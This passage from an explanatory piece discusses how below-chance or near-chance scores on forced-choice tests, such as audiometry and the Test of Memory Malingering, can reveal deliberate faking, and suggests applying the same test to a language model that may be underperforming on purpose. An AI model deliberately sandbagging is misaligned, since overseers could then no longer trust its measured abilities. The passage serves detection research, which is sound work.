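*Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends the same calculation for hearing tests, but notes that a technical or procedural fault can also produce a very low score. For example, if someone had swapped the two response buttons, an honest person with good hearing would get nearly everything wrong. A very low score therefore shows that the person's responses contain information about the right answers, but investigators have to rule out such faults before they infer an intention to fail. Researchers can use the same test on a language model that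 may be underperforming on purpose, provided that relying on a shortcut wouldn't also lead the model to wrong answers, as it did on HANS.

A score near 50% is much weaker evidence, because it could come from real memory loss or from someone who knows the answers and chooses at random. Orthey and colleagues asked 73 people to fake red-green colour blindness and looked for signs of deliberate randomness in the order of their answers. The Test of Memory Malingering addresses the problem by being easier than it looks. Even people with impaired memories usually do well on it, so psychologists may suspect faking at a score as high as 45. Unlike the inference from a score of 15, which needs only the probabilities of guessing, this one depends on knowing how real patients perform.
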